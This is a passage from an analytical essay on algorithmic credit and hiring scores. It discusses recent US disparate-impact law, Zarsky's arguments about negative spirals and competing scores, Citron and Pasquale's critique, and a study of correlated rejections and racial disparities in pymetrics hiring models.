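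### US law as of December 2026

Federal agencies have largely turned against disparate impact since 2025, although the statutes and the main Supreme Court decisions remain. President Trump set the policy on April 23, 2025, in Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). He declared disparate-impact liability inconsistent with the Constitution and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority and review their pending cases. He argued mainly that the fear of lawsuits makes businesses consider race and engage in "racial balancing". The lender that moves 22 loans to reach a ratio of 0.80 would be an example. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and this one applies only as far as existing law allows.

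Since 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had recognized an "effects test" for practices neutral on their face. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test effective July 21, 2026, and now reads the act as not covering disparate impact. The National Consumer Law Center objects in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that this contradicts 50 years of authority from Congress, courts and regulators. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, it is unclear whether courts will accept the new reading. The CFPB's rule also adds limits on special purpose credit programs, which let lenders offer loans to disadvantaged groups.

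In 2015, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. The act also covers home loans, so a mortgage applicant has a firmer basis for a claim than someone who wants a car loan. On January 14, 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) proposed removing its regulations on such claims. Lehman (2026) explains in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that courts would then have to decide when a claim succeeds without the agency's rules to guide them.

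Disparate impact doctrine is most secure in employment, where the Supreme Court recognized it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971 and Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. But on June 9, 2026, the Justice Department announced an opinion from its Office of Legal Counsel that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines are unconstitutional. Under the opinion, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. Barocas and Selbst worried that a predictive score would meet the business necessity test. It would meet the opinion's standard even more easily.

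The opinion accepts only the first of Zarsky's reasons, hidden intent. The department's lawyers would impose liability only when unequal effects create "a strong inference of intentional discrimination", according to a passage quoted in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026). An employer cleared by an inquiry like the one in Zarsky's hypothetical would probably escape liability, however much its score segregated a minority. The opinion guides federal agencies, but National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that it does not amend Title VII or end private plaintiffs' claims.

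The four-fifths guideline may soon disappear too. The OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has removed the guidelines that contain it from its own hiring regulations. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the EEOC projected in its agenda that it would issue a final rule repealing parts of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. The FTC, which Citron and Pasquale wanted to test scores for bias, has also renounced disparate-impact cases, as Law360 reported in *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The agency argued that such cases exceed its authority.

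In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) takes the opposite view. She chaired the EEOC before the change of policy, and sees disparate impact as a way to examine whether a screening tool measures what the job requires. She considers it one of the few existing checks on automated systems that reject qualified people for reasons employers cannot explain.

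Some states have gone further than federal law ever did. An Illinois law that took effect on January 1, 2026 bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups in decisions such as hiring and promotion, and from using zip codes as a proxy for those groups. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending, housing and employment, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026). In his order, Trump had already told the US attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact.

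## Unfairness outside protected groups, and the case for keeping scoring

Every wrong described so far depends on the applicant belonging to a protected group. Zarsky also considers two complaints that don't depend on group membership. The first is that a low score can start a decline that makes the score look accurate. The second is that scorers judge people by correlations rather than by their own conduct. He takes the first seriously and has little sympathy for the second, but he doesn't think either is a reason for society to give up scoring.

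### How a low score can confirm itself

Suppose a woman with a steady job moves house and forgets a final phone bill of $40. The phone company reports the debt to a credit bureau, and her score falls. She then applies for a five-year car loan of $15,000. Because of her score, the lender charges her 18 percent interest instead of 6 percent, which raises her monthly payment from $290 to $381. She could have managed $290, but the higher payment leaves her with no savings when the car breaks down, and she defaults. Her score falls again, and an employer who checks credit records hires someone else. Without that job she falls behind on other bills, and anyone who reads her file will think the original low score was accurate.

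Zarsky calls this a negative spiral. Citron and Pasquale imagine one that spreads from one kind of score to another. A young woman fails to find a job after college, which lowers the "employability" score that employers consult. She takes part-time work in a fast food restaurant, and her credit score drops below 600, perhaps because the formula associates such jobs with risk. Talent analytics companies then label her a "non-innovator" and "waste", and she cannot get full-time work. Both stories are invented, so they are not evidence of how common spirals are.

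Checking a score's accuracy will not reveal a spiral. Suppose 5 of every 100 people who forget a small bill would default on a loan at 6 percent interest, the same as anyone else, but 12 would default at 18 percent. If the lender charges them 18 percent and everyone else 6 percent, its records will show that people who forget bills default more than twice as often as other customers. The correlation is real, so the score satisfies Zarsky's assumption of accuracy, and a program trained on these records will penalize forgotten bills even more. To find out that the higher interest rate caused the extra defaults, the lender would have to offer ordinary terms to a random sample of people with low scores. If it refuses people loans altogether, it doesn't learn whether they would have repaid.

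Zarsky considers spirals less serious than discrimination against groups. People caught in spirals share no visible trait, so their low scores do not stigmatize anyone else. They are also likely to have friends with good scores, who can lend them money or recommend them for a job. When a formula gives a whole minority low scores, the people its members would turn to for help often have low scores too.

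Poor people are less able to rely on friends for help, since they may know nobody who can spare $91 a month. The absence of stigma protects other people but doesn't reduce the woman's own losses. Zarsky's ranking is a reasonable guide to which problem regulators should tackle first, but it is a poor guide to how badly a spiral can hurt someone.

### Separate, competing scores

Zarsky proposes separate, competing scores, so that one bad result does not follow a person everywhere. Suppose equally risky people each apply to four lenders, and each lender rejects 20 percent of them. If the lenders decide independently, a person's chance of being rejected by all four is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent. If they all use the same score and cut-off, it is 20 percent.

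| Lenders that reject the applicant | Independent decisions | One shared score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 people | 8,000 people |
| One | 4,096 | 0 |
| Two | 1,536 | 0 |
| Three | 256 | 0 |
| All four | 16 | 2,000 |

The lenders issue 8,000 rejections in both cases. Independent decisions spread them over 5,904 people, most of whom still have three offers, while the shared score concentrates them on 2,000 people who have none. If two of the lenders used a second, unrelated score, the number of people with no lender would fall from 2,000 to 400. Real applicants are not equally risky, however, and lenders with accurate scores should agree about someone who is very unlikely to repay, so competition between scores can only help people whom a particular score has misjudged.

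The best evidence on how far rejections overlap comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used the same vendor, pymetrics, which has applicants play online games that measure traits such as trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to recognize applicants who play like the client's current employees in the job being filled. The models therefore differ, but they draw on much the same evidence, because twelve of the games are the same for every position and pymetrics reuses a person's results for 330 days.

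On average, the models recommended against 41.8 percent of applicants for a position, which in hiring on this scale usually means rejection. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10 percent were recommended for none of them. If each position had rejected 41.8 percent independently, about 3 percent would have been. Bommasani and colleagues made a more exact comparison using each position's own rejection rate. They found that more people were rejected everywhere than chance would produce, however many positions those people had applied for. Only 522 people applied for exactly ten positions, and 4 percent of them, about 21 people, were recommended for none.

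For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants who heard back from no company was close to what independent decisions would produce. But the economists had designed their résumés to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ. Some people rejected by every pymetrics model may have been poor candidates for all the jobs. The researchers had no measure of applicants' quality or of how well the models predicted performance, so they cannot tell how much of the overlap in rejections was deserved.

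They also ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of the models. The least successful applicant passed 52. In a more realistic version, applicants tried only models that shared applicants with those they had actually faced. An applicant then needed 25 applications to bring the chance of failing everywhere below 1 in 1,000, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

These results support Zarsky's worry about shared scores, but they also complicate his remedy of competing scores. Hundreds of different models still tended to reject the same applicants, probably because they used the same games. Competing scores would need to use different evidence as well as different formulas. Bommasani and colleagues had data from only one vendor, so they could not measure how much a rival would help. They also did not follow applicants after a rejection to see whether a spiral began.

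### When credit scores disagree

Citron and Pasquale call credit scores arbitrary, based partly on a study of 500,000 files in which 29 percent of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three bureaus. But the same variation may limit a downward spiral. A borrower with 640 points at one bureau and 690 at another can still get a loan from a lender that requires 660, if that lender uses the second bureau's score. The advantage disappears if lenders check every bureau and act on the lowest score.

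This protection depends on luck, and a careful borrower could lose a loan because of the same variation. Even after the bureaus adopted a common scoring system, VantageScore, 70 percent of the variation reportedly remained, which suggests that most of it came from differences between the bureaus' files. If so, correcting the files would make the scores fairer to many people, but it would also make the scores more alike, so fewer borrowers would get a second chance.

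Citron and Pasquale also criticize lenders for agreeing too much. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, a single nationwide score replaced the varied judgments of local loan officers. They compare the result to a farm with only one crop, which a single pest can destroy. The two criticisms are compatible if variation is useful when scorers weigh different evidence and harmful when it comes from mistakes. Zarsky's remedy depends on scorers weighing different evidence. A score that included rent payments, for example, might show that the woman with the forgotten phone bill is reliable.

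### Arbitrariness-by-algorithm

Edith Ramirez, who chaired the FTC when Zarsky's article appeared, used the phrase "arbitrariness-by-algorithm" for judging people by correlations rather than by what they have done. Citron and Pasquale adopted the phrase. In one of their examples, a program links efforts to save money with financial distress, so a shopper who buys generic products pays more interest, even if she has never missed a payment.

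Zarsky dismisses the complaint, arguing that every way of choosing borrowers produces mistakes and that human mistakes are less visible. A loan officer who distrusts the shopper because she reminds him of an earlier customer also relies on a correlation, and nobody can inspect his rule. Zarsky adds that being scored as one of a group may hurt her less, since nobody has judged her personally.

All methods make mistakes, but that does not make their mistakes equally acceptable. Suppose a loan officer wrongly refuses 150 of every 1,000 applicants who would repay. A formula that wrongly refuses 100 is an improvement, but one that wrongly refuses 250 is worse, and the loan officer's mistakes do not excuse it. Zarsky can set this problem aside only because he assumes that scoring is acceptably accurate, which Citron and Pasquale dispute. The shopper also cannot see a formula's mistakes if the formula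 is secret.

Defenders of scoring could reply that enough data would correct such mistakes. If the shopper's other purchases suggest that she is well off, the program will stop penalizing her for buying generic products. Citron and Pasquale answer that outsiders cannot test this claim while the systems are secret. Even if the claim is true, it does not fully answer Ramirez's complaint, because a shopper whose other purchases also counted against her would still pay more without having done anything wrong. Zarsky's presumption that private firms may act on their preferences addresses this case better than his point about errors does, because a lender is trying to predict repayment and has no general duty to reward good conduct.

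### Speech, secret lists and a grid for scoring systems

Some of the harms in Citron and Pasquale's rejoinder would remain even if every score were accurate. People who fear that scorers are watching what they say about politics may stop saying it. A rumor of penalties can have this effect even if no scorer has penalized anyone. People who keep quiet may get ordinary scores, so an audit that compared scores would not detect the harm. This harm does not obviously fit any of Zarsky's types of discrimination.

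The rejoinder also objects to secret lists of people with sensitive traits. Zarsky could leave these to data protection law, which he thinks can deal with secrecy and error. But a right to correct mistakes doesn't help someone who is correctly listed as having an illness, because she needs a rule against making or using the list.

Citron and Pasquale would judge scoring systems by how open and how revisable they are, and they set out the possibilities in a grid of 16 boxes. If the woman with the forgotten $40 bill could see how it affected her score, she would know what had gone wrong. If she could also have the score revised before she applied for the car loan, her spiral would end there. But neither openness nor revisability would stop a lender from openly lowering people's scores for buying halal meat.

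Discrimination theory addresses whether people with unpopular opinions deserve the same protection as racial or religious groups. Zarsky returned to that theory in *An Analytic Challenge* (2018), where he asks whether the list of protected groups should grow and whether "intent" should cover new kinds of culpable conduct. If the list grew, some of the unfairness described in this section could count as discrimination. But Zarsky's summary of the essay doesn't say he has changed his mind about spirals or arbitrariness, so it gives no reason to revise his 2014 conclusions.

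### Whether automation curbs prejudice

Zarsky's main positive argument for scoring is that automation can curb human prejudice and is easier to supervise than human judgment. A bank with 500 loan officers has to check all of their habits, and some will have biases they are unaware of. If the bank replaces their judgment with one formula, it only has to check that formula.

Citron and Pasquale answer that there is "nothing unbiased about scoring systems", because people write the code and supply the data. For example, if lenders discriminate against a minority, its members will have more difficulty paying their bills. Their late payments then enter the next model as neutral evidence of unreliability. This negative spiral affects a whole group, so Zarsky's reasons for treating spirals as less serious do not apply.

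Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, accept that bias can enter this way but argue that it should be easier to find in an algorithm than in a manager's decision. They distinguish the screener, the program that scores applicants, from the trainer, which builds the screener from past data. People choose which outcome the trainer predicts, which factors it considers and which past cases it learns from. Those choices can carry bias, but a firm can record them for an investigator to examine. The investigator can also change one detail in an application and run the screener again. Nobody can rerun a manager's decision this way, and the manager may lie about why he rejected someone or may not know.

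Kleinberg and colleagues argue that the benefit depends on regulation that requires firms to store the training data and the other parts of the system and make them available for examination. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. They also think an algorithm removes the bias of unstructured human decisions only if its builders choose the right objective and data. Zarsky's claim about supervision is therefore sound for a lender that keeps these records but doubtful otherwise.

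One of their examples conflicts with Zarsky's remedy for explicit discrimination. Suppose teachers write weaker recommendation letters for Black students than the students deserve. A program given each applicant's race can detect that Black students get better college grades than their letters suggest, and adjust its predictions. Zarsky would keep race out of the data, so the program would use the letters without that adjustment.

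Kleinberg and colleagues also point to gains that do not depend on reducing prejudice. They cite research on pretrial jailing decisions in New York, which estimated that an algorithm could in principle cut the number of people jailed by 42 percent with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic people made up nine in ten jail inmates, so they would benefit most.

The pymetrics data provide a test of automation in practice. The games do not ask about race, and pymetrics tries to remove disparities from each model it builds. Across all positions combined, no racial group's recommendation rate fell below four-fifths of the highest group's. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately, almost 11 percent had a statistically significant disparity against Black applicants that failed the four-fifths guideline. Those positions received about 26 percent of Black applicants' applications.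 If the models had recommended Black applicants there at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications would have gone forward. About 5 percent of positions had such a disparity against Asian applicants. Only 40 percent of applicants reported their race, and the researchers expect their figures understate the problem.

These findings support Citron and Pasquale's warning that disparities can survive without any explicit use of race, even when the vendor tries to prevent them. The findings do not refute Zarsky, because he compares scores with human judgment and the study has no record of whom the same employers' managers would have chosen. Selmi expects algorithms to discriminate less than people do. The experiment with fictitious résumés found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7 percent of positions, but this result cannot be compared directly with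 the pymetrics figures to test that expectation. The experiment compared applicants who were alike on paper, while the pymetrics figures compare real people who may have played the games differently.

The study largely supports Zarsky on supervision. No researcher could have 495 hiring managers assess 939 people without the managers' moods affecting the results. But pymetrics's own researchers had pooled the results from all employers and reported no disparity large enough to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues found the disparities only because the company agreed to share its data. They worry that their findings will make other vendors less willing to share data, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers.
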